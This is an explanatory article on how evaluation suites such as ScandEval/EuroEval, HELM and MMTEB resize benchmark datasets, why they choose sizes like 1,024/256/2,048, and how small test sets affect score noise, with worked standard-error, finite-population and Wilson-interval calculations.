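# Resizing Benchmark Datasets to Fixed Splits: Effects on Comparability and on the Reliability of Small Test Sets

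## What does it mean to resize a benchmark dataset?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question, or labelled example, is called an item. In the Danish dataset AngryTweets, for instance, an item is a tweet with the label (positive, neutral or negative) that human annotators gave it. The model predicts a label for each tweet, and a program checks the predictions against the annotators' labels and combines the results into a single score. Often that score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Some tasks need another measure, such as the F1 score, which evaluators commonly use when the task is to find the names of people and places in a text. It penalises both missed names and wrongly identified ones.

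An evaluation suite runs many such datasets under one procedure. Suites often resize the published datasets, meaning that they keep only some of the items, divide the items up differently, or both. For example, ScandEval, a suite for the Scandinavian languages that now covers others too and is called EuroEval, cuts most of its datasets to 1,024 training, 256 validation and 2,048 test items. These three groups are the dataset's splits, and cutting one has quite different effects from cutting another.

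### What the three splits are for

The division into training, validation and test splits comes from models that learn a task from labelled examples. A language model first trains on a large body of general text. An evaluator can then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on labelled items for the task, taken from the training split. The evaluator uses the validation split to make decisions during fine-tuning, above all when to stop, since a model that trains too long on a small set starts to memorise it. *ScandEval* (Nielsen, 2023) stops fine-tuning once the model's error on the validation split has not fallen for 90 training steps. The evaluator uses the test split only after fine-tuning ends, to calculate the reported score.

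Validation and test items have to stay separate because any score used to choose a model overstates that model's performance. In *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, van der Goot (2021) argues that this separation has weakened. Researchers now use the validation split in every training run of a neural network, so they tend to compare versions of their own model on the test split. In his random samples of papers from a leading language-processing conference, the share that tried fewer than four new models on the test data fell from half in 2010 to a quarter in 2020. The more often researchers consult a test set, the more their design choices adapt to its particular items.

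Evaluators often test large generative models without fine-tuning, so the model's parameters never change. They put a few solved items from the training split into the prompt, add an unsolved one and read off the answer. *Encoder vs Decoder* (Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp, 2024), which extended ScandEval to these models, treats the examples in the prompt as the counterpart of training data. It uses 12 examples for sentiment, 8 for named entity recognition and mostly 4 for question answering, so a sentiment prompt holds about one percent of the 1,024 training items. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM suite, uses five examples by default, shows the same five with every test item, and repeats the evaluation with three different sets. The validation split is less important here because there is no training to stop. An evaluator can use it to choose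 the wording of the prompt, or ignore it. The test split serves the same purpose for prompted models as for fine-tuned ones.

### Five operations under one name

People use "resizing" for at least five different operations, and a suite may apply several of them to the same dataset.

- Capping the test set means scoring the model on no more than a fixed number of test items, usually a random subsample, in which every item has the same chance of a place. HELM's settings for CNN/DailyMail, a news summarisation dataset, allow at most 1,000.
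- A cap on the training set leaves the test items alone and gives the model less to learn from. ScandEval fine-tunes every model on 1,024 items, however many the creators of the dataset supplied.
- Redrawing the splits means pooling all the items, shuffling them and dealing out new training, validation and test sets. AngryTweets is probably a case. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AngryTweets* lists 2,437 training tweets, 1,047 test tweets and no validation split, while ScandEval's version has 2,048 test tweets. If ScandEval started from this release, at least 1,001 of its test tweets were once training tweets.
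- With a selected subset, a rule takes the place of chance. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) describes a growing body of work that tries to recover the conclusions of a full benchmark from a small set of its items.
- Shrinking the document collection applies to search tasks, where a model has to find the relevant texts for a query. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MMTEB*, reduced collections of more than 5 million documents to 250,000 at most.

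In a search task, the queries are the test items and the documents are what the model searches through, so shrinking the document collection is different from capping the test set. Most of the computation goes into the documents, because the models in *MMTEB* must turn every text into a list of numbers, an embedding, before they can compare any of them. Removing documents also removes wrong answers, which can make the remaining queries easier even if no queries are removed. To limit this, Enevoldsen and colleagues had several existing models rank the documents for each query and kept the top 250, the ones another model is most likely to rank wrongly. They also capped the test set by drawing 1,000 queries at random wherever a dataset had more. At 250 documents for each of 1,000 queries, the ceiling is 250,000 documents.

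Stratified sampling falls between drawing a random subsample and selecting a subset. An evaluator draws items at random within each category, so that the small set has the same share of, for example, positive, neutral and negative items as the full set. *MMTEB* asked contributors to shrink their datasets this way before submitting them. By contrast, a subset built from the most informative items may have an average score unlike that of the full set, and estimating the full-set average from it takes a statistical model.

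Redrawing carries a risk that neither cap does. Many datasets contain several items from the same source, such as sentences from one newspaper article, and the creators may have kept each article within a single split. After a shuffle, sentences from one article can appear in both the training and the test data, and the model can then score higher by recognising the article. Van der Goot reports that Søgaard and colleagues raised this objection to earlier proposals to use random splits. When he had to re-split data for his own experiments, he took the validation and test sets from the end of each file instead of shuffling. The sentences in these files were often in date order.

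Leaving whole datasets out of a suite also saves money, but it is not resizing in the sense used here, because it changes what the suite covers without changing the score on each remaining dataset. For example, HELM gave each evaluation a priority from 1 to 4 and ran every model on only the first two levels.

### One dataset, before and after

A hypothetical dataset contains restaurant reviews, each labelled positive, neutral or negative. Its creators published 12,000 training, 1,000 validation and 4,096 test items, a total of 17,096. A benchmark suite reduces the dataset to 1,024 training, 256 validation and 2,048 test items. The suite uses 3,328 items in total and leaves out the other 13,768.

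The new sizes alone do not show how the suite arrived at them. It may have randomly subsampled each split separately, or pooled all the items and redrawn the splits. The table shows where the items come from in each case. For the redrawn splits, the numbers are rounded averages over many possible shuffles.

| Resized split | Each split cut separately | All splits redrawn from the pool |
|---|---|---|
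| 1,024 training items | all from the original training split | 719 from training, 60 from validation, 245 from test |
| 256 validation items | all from the original validation split | 180 from training, 15 from validation, 61 from test |
| 2,048 test items | all from the original test split | 1,438 from training, 120 from validation, 491 from test |

Both methods change the tested items, but to different degrees. Separate cuts keep a random half of the original test set, so two evaluators who each draw their own half will have only about 1,024 items in common. Redrawing keeps about 491 of the original 4,096 items, or 12 percent. Publishing the draw, as Nielsen did with the ScandEval splits, at least lets all users of a suite test on the same items.

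The model also learns from less than a tenth of the former training data, whichever method the suite chose. ScandEval trains the model in batches of 32, so one pass through the data now takes 32 steps instead of the 375 needed for the original split. The change is slight for a prompted model, which still sees 12 examples, now drawn from a smaller pool.

The redrawn test set includes 1,438items that were in the original training split, or 70 percent of the set. Apart from the problem of shared sources, these items do no harm when the suite itself fine-tunes a model on the new training split. But a model that encountered the original training split earlier, through fine-tuning or in its pretraining data, may have seen their correct labels. Evaluators can seldom rule this out. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* flags the cases that developers have disclosed, but reports that it lacked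 precise information about the training data for most of its 30 models.

### Two things a test score can estimate

Suppose a model gets 1,536 of the 2,048 test items right, a score of 75 percent. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, treats such a score as an experimental result, a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. For a resized dataset, that quantity could be either the score the model would have got on the full original test set or the model's ability on all questions of that kind, including those nobody has written.

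Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for benchmarks in general in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. For a resized dataset, one must also specify which fixed set is meant, and here it is the original 4,096 items.

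Estimating the full original score is the more modest aim. If the suite cut each split separately, the evaluator already knows half of the answer:

full score = ½ × score on the kept items + ½ × score on the dropped items

If the model gets 1,495 of the 2,048 dropped items right, or 73 percent, its full score is 74 percent. The resized score of 75 percent is then off by one point, half the gap between the scores on the two halves. The possible error shrinks as the suite keeps more items. If it keeps all 4,096, the only remaining uncertainty is prediction noise, the variation from a model answering the same item differently on different runs.

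Estimating general ability is harder, because even a score on all 4,096 items is only an estimate of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as if they were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The skill the benchmark is meant to measure is the model's average score over that population. On this view, the benchmark's creators could as easily have collected 4,096 other reviews, and the score would have been slightly different. This variation is data noise, and a resized test set has more of it than the original because it has fewer items.

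The uncertainty in a score depends on which accuracy it is meant to estimate. The textbook standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates, treats the items as a random sample from something larger. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, the simple version of that formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The summary illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Comparing a ScandEval result with a published score on the original dataset requires an estimate of benchmark accuracy, while a restaurant chain choosing a model to sort next year's reviews needs an estimate of generalized accuracy.

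What counts as "all questions of that kind" depends on how the creators made the items. ScandEval's own grammar dataset, ScaLA, contains correct sentences and sentences that Nielsen corrupted by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. A high score on it is evidence that a model can recognise those two kinds of error. A larger sample of items made the same way would not show whether the model can also recognise the mistakes that learners of Danish make.

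Some resizing operations also change what the score estimates. After a redraw, the 2,048 test items are a sample of all 17,096 items. If the original splits were random, as in AngryTweets, the pool and the old test set are alike on average, and the resized score still estimates the old one for a model that has seen neither. This no longer holds if the original training split contained older reviews and the test split newer ones. Capping the training set changes the quantity more directly, because the model being scored has learned from 1,024 reviews instead of the original 12,000.

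## Why do evaluation suites cap dataset sizes, and how do they choose the numbers?

Evaluation suites cap dataset sizes mainly because their costs multiply. Every model has to run on every dataset, and many suites repeat each run to average out chance:

number of runs = models × datasets × repetitions

Nielsen tested more than 100 models on ScandEval's 14 Danish, Swedish and Norwegian datasets, fine-tuning each model ten times per dataset. For 100 models, that is 14,000 rounds of fine-tuning and testing. This took about 1,000 hours on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics processor (GPU), so each round took a little over four minutes on average. One extra minute per round would have added 233 hours.

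### What a cap saves

For a fine-tuned model, most of the compute saved by capping dataset sizes comes from the training split. By a common rule of thumb, training on an item takes about three times as much compute as scoring one, because the model also has to work out how to adjust its parameters. ScandEval's stopping rule requires at least about 90 training steps of 32 items each, or 2,880 items in total. Processing them takes roughly as much compute as scoring 8,640 test items, while the test split has only 2,048. The validation split also takes more compute than its size suggests, because the model has to score it again every time the program checks whether to stop training.

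ScandEval's 1,000 hours would grow to more than 10,000 if all 14 datasets had 12,000 training items, like the restaurant-review example, and models needed the same number of passes through the data. The true figure would be lower because models generally need fewer passes through a larger set.

The cost of testing a prompted model depends on how much text it reads, which providers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). The 2024 version of ScandEval by Nielsen and colleagues has 31 datasets with 56,320 test items in total. Each prompt, including its solved examples, is around 1,000 tokens long, or 2,000 for question answering. One pass through all the test items therefore takes about 70 million tokens, and ten passes take about 700 million. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, ten passes would cost $700 for one model and $70,000 for a hundred. Halving the test sets would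 halve this cost, but cutting the training split would not reduce it.

According to EuroEval's release notes, storing the answers of open models also made their evaluation about 33 percent faster. The same release let users test on the validation split alone, which at the standard sizes has 256 items instead of the test split's 2,048. This option was mainly meant for paid models. A later version made the validation split the default to stop developers from adapting their models to the test set, a habit van der Goot had criticised. Users now have to request the test split.

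HELM caps each scenario (a use case together with its dataset) at 1,000 test items. This limits only the cost of testing, because HELM does not fine-tune its models. Scenarios can have fewer items, whereas ScandEval tries to make every dataset the same size. With three repetitions, each model gives at most 3,000 answers per HELM scenario, not counting extra runs with altered inputs, compared with 20,480 for a standard ScandEval dataset. Even with the cap, HELM's first evaluation of 30 models required about $38,000 in fees to commercial providers and 19,500 GPU hours for the open models.

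### How ScandEval arrived at 1,024, 256 and 2,048

Nielsen considered cost, but he also wanted to compare models across languages, so he gave all the datasets the same format and size. If the Norwegian reviews had five times as many training items as the Danish tweets, a model might do better in Norwegian only because it had more to learn from. Equal sizes remove that advantage, but they do not make the tasks equally hard. For example, classifying a tweet may be harder than classifying a review.

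He also saw an advantage in a small training split, which makes scores depend more on what a model learned in pretraining and less on the fine-tuning. That suits a leaderboard for people choosing between published models. For comparison, he tested a model with random parameters and no pretraining.

To choose a training size, Nielsen ran trials on shortened datasets for named entity recognition, sentiment and grammar. He used about ten models of roughly the same size, each pretrained on a different language, from Danish to Arabic. For each training size, he looked at how far apart the models' scores were and how long training took. He says he found "qualitatively" that 1,024 items were enough to tell the models apart in a reasonable time. He set no minimum gap between the models' scores and no limit on training time.

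The trial models probably made this test too easy. A model trained only on Arabic should do much worse on Danish tweets than one trained on Danish, at almost any training size. Leaderboard users often have to choose between two good Danish models, and the trials provide less evidence about whether 1,024 items are enough for that.

Nielsen wanted the test split to be as large as possible, to make the scores more robust, but its size was limited by the smallest dataset, probably AngryTweets. The Hugging Face release of AngryTweets has 3,484 tweets, so 2,204 remain after 1,280 go to training and validation. All three ScandEval split sizes are powers of two, and 2,048 is the largest power of two that fits. According to the documentation of DaNLP, a Danish language-processing toolkit, the original dataset had 4,122 tweets, which would lead to the same test size.

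ScandEval's Danish grammar dataset has a full training set of 5,342 items, included in the Hugging Face copy *scala*, so a shortage of data did not force the choice of 1,024 training items. The validation size of 256 was a compromise between checking the model reasonably well during training and keeping the check fast.

In question answering, the chosen size affected the dataset's content. Nielsen's ScandiQA has about 7,800 items per language, including questions that the accompanying text does not answer. Nielsen found 1,024 training items too few for this task, so he left the unanswerable questions out of ScandEval's version. The resized dataset therefore cannot test whether a model recognises that a text contains no answer.

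### The sizes in use today

The 2024 extension to German, Dutch and English kept the training and validation sizes for all 31 datasets, but seven of the test sets have only 1,024 items. These include the test sets for Danish, German and Dutch named entities and for Faroese grammar. Nielsen and colleagues warn that the datasets in their overview "have been re-sized and do not represent the sizes of the original". The warning is useful because the datasets keep familiar names. A reader who sees a score on SQuAD, a well-known English question-answering dataset, could easily assume it comes from the full test set.

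By 2026 the suite covered 18 European languages, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of evaluation in Icelandic. EuroEval's contributor guide still recommends 1,024, 256 and 2,048 items, but only "ideally". Contributors are also expected to respect existing splits, so that EuroEval's training items come from the original training split. This rules out the kind of redrawing AngryTweets probably went through.

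Many of the newer datasets are too small for the standard sizes. The table shows some of the exceptions in EuroEval's release notes up to August 2025.

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test | Test share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard size | 1,024 | 256 | 2,048 | 62% |
| NRK-Quiz-QA (Norwegian quiz questions) | 635 | 256 | 2,048 | 70% |
| IcelandicKnowledge (Icelandic culture and history) | 845 | 128 | 1,024 | 51% |
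| NorCommonSenseQA (Norwegian common sense) | 128 | 128 | 787 | 75% |
| Belebele (reading comprehension, per language) | 256 | 64 | 580 | 64% |
| FoSent (Faroese sentiment) | 74 | 35 | 283 | 72% |

When items are scarce, the maintainers usually shrink the training split first. This matters little for prompted models but is a problem for fine-tuned ones, and the maintainers enlarged Belebele's training split because the earlier one was too small for fine-tuning. The exceptions also weaken the original argument for uniform sizes. A fine-tuned model now learns sentiment from 74 items in Faroese and 1,024 in Danish, so a difference between its two scores may come from the amount of training data.

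The standard sizes cut large datasets drastically. The Jentoft dataset of Norwegian grammar has 107,085 items, and EuroEval uses 3,328 of them, or 3 percent. The original test split had 10,487 items, five times as many as the resized one. EuroEval offers a few datasets, including the grammar dataset Dutch CoLA, in both resized and full versions, with a warning that the full version is much slower.

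*MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) set different priorities. Smart, who published the ScandEval paper under the name Nielsen, generated reading-comprehension questions from Wikipedia in 306 languages and tested models in the 261 that had at least 1,024 training, 32 validation and 128 test items. The training size is the fixed requirement, and the test set can be very small. Tongan, for instance, has 1,187 items, which leaves at most 131 for testing after the training and validation minimums.

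Smart supports the choice of 1,024 items by citing the 2023 paper as having found that number sufficient for reading comprehension. But the trials described in that paper covered named entities, sentiment and grammar, and in reading comprehension 1,024 items had been too few until he removed the unanswerable questions. The number may still be adequate for *MultiWikiQA*, where every question has an answer in the text, though it was originally judged sufficient for other tasks.

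EuroEval also saves time by limiting which datasets it runs. New datasets often start as "unofficial", which keeps them out of the default evaluation. The maintainers also removed all the machine-translated versions of ARC, a set of science questions, because their scores correlated nearly 100 percent with scores on translations of another knowledge test, MMLU. They had measured what they would lose by removing ARC, but their published reasons for the 2,048 test items include no such measurement.

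### Why agent benchmarks are so small

The pressure to cut is much stronger for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Each step needs a new call to the model, and the model usually has to reread everything that has happened so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a task with *n* steps requires the model to read

1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 tokens

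For 40 steps, that is 820,000 tokens, the same number as in 820 of ScandEval's sentiment prompts. Providers often charge less for text a model has recently processed, which reduces the price difference without eliminating it.

Kapoor and colleagues, who built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to compare agents on nine benchmarks, reported in 2025 that 21,730 runs had cost about $40,000. That is an average of $1.84 per run, where a run is one attempt at one task. At that price, running a single model through 2,048 tasks ten times, as ScandEval does with its test items, would cost nearly as much as all 21,730 runs.

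As expected, agent benchmarks have few items. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) lists the number of tasks in each of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks. The smallest, AssistantBench, has 33, and the largest, a set of competitive programming problems, has 307. The nine benchmarks have 1,117 tasks in total, little more than half the size of one standard ScandEval test set.

Four of the nine (AssistantBench, GAIA, SciCode and SWE-bench Verified Mini) are reduced versions of larger benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified Mini contains 50 of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But cost does not explain every reduction. GAIA has 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, but its creators withheld the answers to about 300 to prevent cheating. The leaderboard uses 165 questions, about the number with public answers.

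### Which sizes rest on a measurement of reliability?

ScandEval's test size of 2,048 is the number of test items that were available in every dataset. Nielsen does not derive it from the size of the differences he wanted to detect. The case for uniform test sets is also weaker than the case for uniform training sets. Training a model on more items tends to raise its score, but testing it on more items reduces the noise in its measured accuracy without changing the expected value. EuroEval could therefore use all 10,487 of Jentoft's test items without giving Norwegian an unfair advantage, though the extra precision would take more computing time. HELM's cap of 1,000 is also a practical choice, a round number set to limit the budget. Researchers later studied whether rankings survive such a cap.

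The maintainers do care about test size. Nielsen and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of models for using only 25 items per class, and another for using test sets of 19, 12 and 7 items. They describe a third study's average of 538 items as a significant improvement, but they don't say how large a test set needs to be.

Contributors can check a chosen size informally with little effort. *adding a dataset*, a guide for contributors to the text-embedding benchmark MTEB, includes an example that groups documents by topic. The code shuffles the documents, splits them into batches of 512 and keeps the first four, which happens to make 2,048 again. According to a comment in the code, scores stayed consistent when the contributor changed the random seed, which determines the shuffle and therefore which documents are kept. The comment omits how many seeds the contributor tried and how similar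 the scores were, but it gives a reason for the size that others can test.

*Enough Is Enough* (2024) varied the amount of test data and the method of sampling it to find when the ranking of dependency parsers, programs that work out the grammatical relations between the words of a sentence, became reliable. Within one language and type of text, 5,000 tokens were enough, or 10,000 if the test data was close to the training data. At 20 words per sentence, 5,000 tokens make only about 250 sentences, but a parser makes a prediction for every word, so a sentence provides more information than a tweet with a single label. A small test set can therefore be enough for ranking, but the number does not apply to sentiment or question answering.

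For agents, Hardy and colleagues calculated which additional runs would make a ranking more reliable. They analysed the leaderboard's results together with those of a second collection of benchmarks. Their starting point is that a score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. In simplified notation, with *V* for variance, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

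reliability = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model–task)/*t* + *V*(model–scaffold)/*s* + *V*(rest)/(*t* × *s*)]

where *t* is the number of tasks and *s* the number of scaffolds. *V*(model) measures the lasting differences between models, which are what the ranking should capture. *V*(model–task) measures how far models differ in the tasks that suit them, and *V*(model–scaffold) does the same for scaffolds. More tasks reduce the model–task and remaining variance, but leave the model–scaffold variance untouched.

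Suppose the four variances, in the order of the formula, are 1, 2, 0.5 and 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.76, and each model needs 100 runs. Increasing the number of tasks to 500 raises the reliability only to 0.80 and requires 1,000 runs per model. Keeping the original 50 tasks but using four scaffolds raises it to 0.85 and requires 200 runs.

The real data show the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited similar tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model rankings by at most about 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks across the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, instead of drawing them all from one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. They project that better allocation could cut costs by up to 83 percent. These figures are projections from a statistical model, and the estimates of scaffold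 effects are rough because most of the nine benchmarks have results for only two scaffolds.

The answer also depends on what the leaderboard is meant to rank. For complete systems, each a particular model with a particular scaffold, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 at the existing sizes. A company choosing between finished products could therefore rely on the rankings from these small benchmarks. For the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding scaffolds would often be a better use of money than adding tasks.

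## How much noise does a small test set add to one score?

With 2,048 test items, a measured accuracy is usually within two percentage points of the accuracy the model would reach on an unlimited supply of similar items. With 256 items, the size of EuroEval's current default validation split, it can easily be five points off. Both figures are calculated by assuming a large number of items drawn independently and at random, and resized datasets do not always meet those conditions.

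### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of all similar questions correctly. A randomly drawn item then scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*. The variance of its score, meaning the average squared distance from *p*, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

For *n* independent items, the variances add up to *n* × *p*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is the total score divided by *n*, and dividing a quantity by *n* divides its variance by *n*². That leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root is the standard error:

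standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The evaluator does not know *p*, so they use the measured accuracy instead. The average of many independent items roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), in which 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The table gives this margin for a model with 70 percent accuracy.

| Test items | A case of this size | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
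|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | a small agent benchmark | 4.6 | ±9.0 |
| 256 | EuroEval's standard validation split | 2.9 | ±5.6 |
| 1,000 | HELM's cap | 1.4 | ±2.8 |
| 2,048 | EuroEval's standard test split | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
| 10,000 | roughly the original Jentoft test split | 0.5 | ±0.9 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*. To get from 2.0 points to 1.0, a suite would need 8,192 test items. Lucky and unlucky items partly cancel out, so quadrupling the number of items typically only doubles the surplus of lucky over unlucky ones. Averaged over four times as many items, that doubled surplus changes the score by half as much.

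The first few hundred items therefore narrow the margin by far the most. Going from 100 to 256 items narrows it by 3.4 points, while going from 2,048 to 10,000 narrows it by only 1.1. So cutting Jentoft's test split to a fifth of its size reduces precision less than it may seem to. The loss is much greater for datasets that were small to begin with. With EuroEval's 283 Faroese sentiment items, an accuracy of 70 percent would have a margin of 5.3 points.

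The margin also depends on the accuracy. With 2,048 items, it is largest at 50 percent accuracy, where it is 2.2 points, and falls to 1.3 points at 90 percent. The formula holds only for items scored as either right or wrong. If an item can earn partial credit, *p*(1 − *p*) overstates the noise, so Miller recommends calculating the variance directly from the item scores.

### When the target is the full original score

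The margins above are for generalized accuracy, the model's performance on all similar questions. An evaluator who only wants to know what the model would have scored on the original test set can use a smaller margin.

In the restaurant-review example, the suite keeps 2,048 of 4,096 test items, and the resized score is off by half the gap between the scores on the kept and the dropped items. At 70 percent accuracy, each half has a standard error of 1.01 points. The gap between two independent halves has a standard error √2 times as large, or 1.43 points, and half of that is 0.72. The 95 percent margin is therefore 1.4 points instead of 2.0. For *n* items drawn at random from an original test set of *N*, statisticians multiply the standard error by the finite population correction:

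√((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))

The correction is close to 1 when *n* is a tiny part of *N* and 0 when the suite keeps every item, so it makes little difference unless the suite keeps a large share. For Jentoft, where the suite keeps 2,048 of 10,487 test items, it reduces the margin only from 2.0 to 1.8 points.

Published results agree closely with the formula. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, recorded which of the 14,042 MMLU questions six small open models answered correctly. They then worked out how far the score on a random subset differs from the full score. The table compares their figures, averaged over the six models, with the margins the formulas give for those models' accuracies.

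| Items in the subset | Formula, uncorrected | Formula, corrected | Error found by Lin and colleagues (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.93 | 5.88 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 2.97 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 2,000 | 2.10 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 5,000 | 1.33 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested random subsets on 70 benchmarks. By the formula, the errors from keeping 10, 20 and 50 percent of a benchmark should be in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. The average errors were 3.17, 2.11 and 1.05 points on the 44 text benchmarks. On ten agent benchmarks they were larger, at 5.48, 3.65 and 1.82 points, but in the same ratio. The share of items kept is therefore a poor guide to precision by itself, since half of a small benchmark is still a small test set.

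They also found that an unrepresentative subset tends to affect all models alike. Models mostly fail on the same items, so a subset that happens to be easy raises nearly every score on the leaderboard, and testing more models does not average this out. Such a shift affects a paired comparison of two models on the same items much less.

The correction has to match how the suite made its test set. If the suite redrew all the splits from the pool, the new test set shares only about 491 items with the original one. Even if the original splits were random too, the margin for the original score is then about 2.2 points, more than the uncorrected 2.0, because the original score has its own noise from 3,605 items that are not in the new test set. If the suite chose a subset deliberately, neither the correction nor the standard error is valid, since both assume that the items were picked at random.

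The correction also should not be used when the target is generalized accuracy. It would give a margin of zero to an evaluator who scored all 4,096 reviews, but those reviews are themselves a sample, and a sample of that size has a margin of 1.4 points. The margin between the kept items and the original set combines with the margin between the original set and all reviews as a sum of squares. Since 1.4² + 1.4² is about 2.0², the result is the uncorrected margin. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for stopping an evaluation early, handles the two steps separately. The method first calculates an interval for the score on the full pool of items, then widens it by an allowance that depends on the size of the pool, not on how many items the model answered.

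### Data noise and prediction noise

Prediction noise, from answers that change between runs, remains even when a suite scores every item, a point also made in *CleanScore* (2026), on a method for auditing benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of items:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model gets item *i* right, and let *p* be the average of *pᵢ* over items. The data variance is the variance of *pᵢ* across items, and the prediction variance is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). When each answer is scored right or wrong, the two add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the standard error from a single run already includes both kinds of noise.

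Two imaginary models illustrate the difference between data noise and prediction noise. The first always gets the same 70 percent of items right and fails the rest, while the second has a 70 percent chance of getting each item right. Both have an accuracy of 70 percent and, on 2,048 items, a margin of error of 2.0 points, but the first model's noise is all data noise and the second's is all prediction noise. If an evaluator runs the first model ten times on the same items, its score is identical each time and looks perfectly precise, but it would still change with a different set of 2,048 items.

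Reruns cannot reveal data noise because they use the same questions each time. Wang criticises evaluators who report the spread between runs as their only error bar. In his example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and neither changes its answers between runs. The second model would lead by two points in every rerun. But the choice of questions alone gives the number of correct answers a standard deviation of 5, so the lead is no evidence that the second model is better.

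Making a model deterministic does not reduce the total noise either. Evaluators can lower its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, until it always gives its most likely answer. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test where the model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. At the normal temperature, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model is certain to get each item either right or wrong, so the prediction variance is zero and the data variance is 1/4. The total is the same, but none of it shows up as differences between reruns. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, follow this pattern. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

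The finite population correction reduces only the data noise in the gap between the resized score and the model's average score over many runs on the original. If the two kinds of noise are equally large, the margin for 2,048 of 4,096 items is 1.7 points, not 1.4.

Sometimes only prediction noise matters. Wang mentions a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to know exactly those questions, and important unsolved problems, where the solution itself is valuable. Most benchmarks, however, use their items to measure a wider ability.

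### Do harder items make up for a small number?

Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks. One defence of this is that a model can guess its way through multiple-choice questions but not through a long software repair, so each success is stronger evidence of ability. Wang accepts this argument in the extreme case where a model solves a famous open problem, since a sample of one would then be enough.

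He objects that the defence works only while success is nearly impossible. As long as every model fails, the benchmark can't show which is better. Once models solve a fair share of the tasks, success is no longer remarkable and the usual statistics apply. He imagines a system that answers each task by picking at random between two models' attempts. When only one of them succeeds, the system has an even chance of passing, even though nobody could have guessed the solution.

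The standard error formula leads to the same conclusion, since item difficulty affects it only through *p*. A model that solves 40 percent of the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini has a margin of 13.6 points, the same as if it had answered 40 percent of 50 trivia questions correctly. Wang does see a way for small, hard tests to be informative. A job interviewer learns a lot from a single problem by watching how the candidate solves it, whereas a benchmark usually records only success or failure. Designers who want fewer, harder tasks would have to record more about each attempt.

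### Where the normal approximation fails

The margin of error is itself unreliable on very small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve). They drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100 percent, simulated test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, and counted how often the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy. It did so 92.5 percent of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

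Most of the shortfall comes from very strong and very weak models. With 100 items and a true accuracy of 50 percent, the interval contains the true value about 94 percent of the time, but at 95 percent accuracy this falls to about 88 percent. The formula estimates the noise from the measured score, so when a model makes very few mistakes by luck, its score also appears to have very little noise. If it makes none, the margin is zero. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals of zero width, and others that extended above 100 percent, in real results on a 15-problem mathematics competition and a 20-question test of tool use.

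They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval turns the calculation around. For each possible true accuracy, it uses the noise that a model of that accuracy would have, and it keeps the accuracies for which the measured score would not be surprising. With *z* = 1.96 and a measured accuracy *a*, the interval is

(*a* + *z*²/2*n*)/(1 + *z*²/*n*) ± *z*√(4*na*(1 − *a*) + *z*²)/(2*n*(1 + *z*²/*n*))

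If a model gets 18 of 20 items right, the standard formula gives an interval of 90 ± 13.1 percent, or 76.9 to 103.1 percent. The Wilson interval runs from 69.9 to 97.2 percent, so it stays below 100 percent but also allows for a much weaker model. Its half-width is 13.7 points, and its centre is 83.6 percent, about what the model would score with two more right answers and two more wrong ones.

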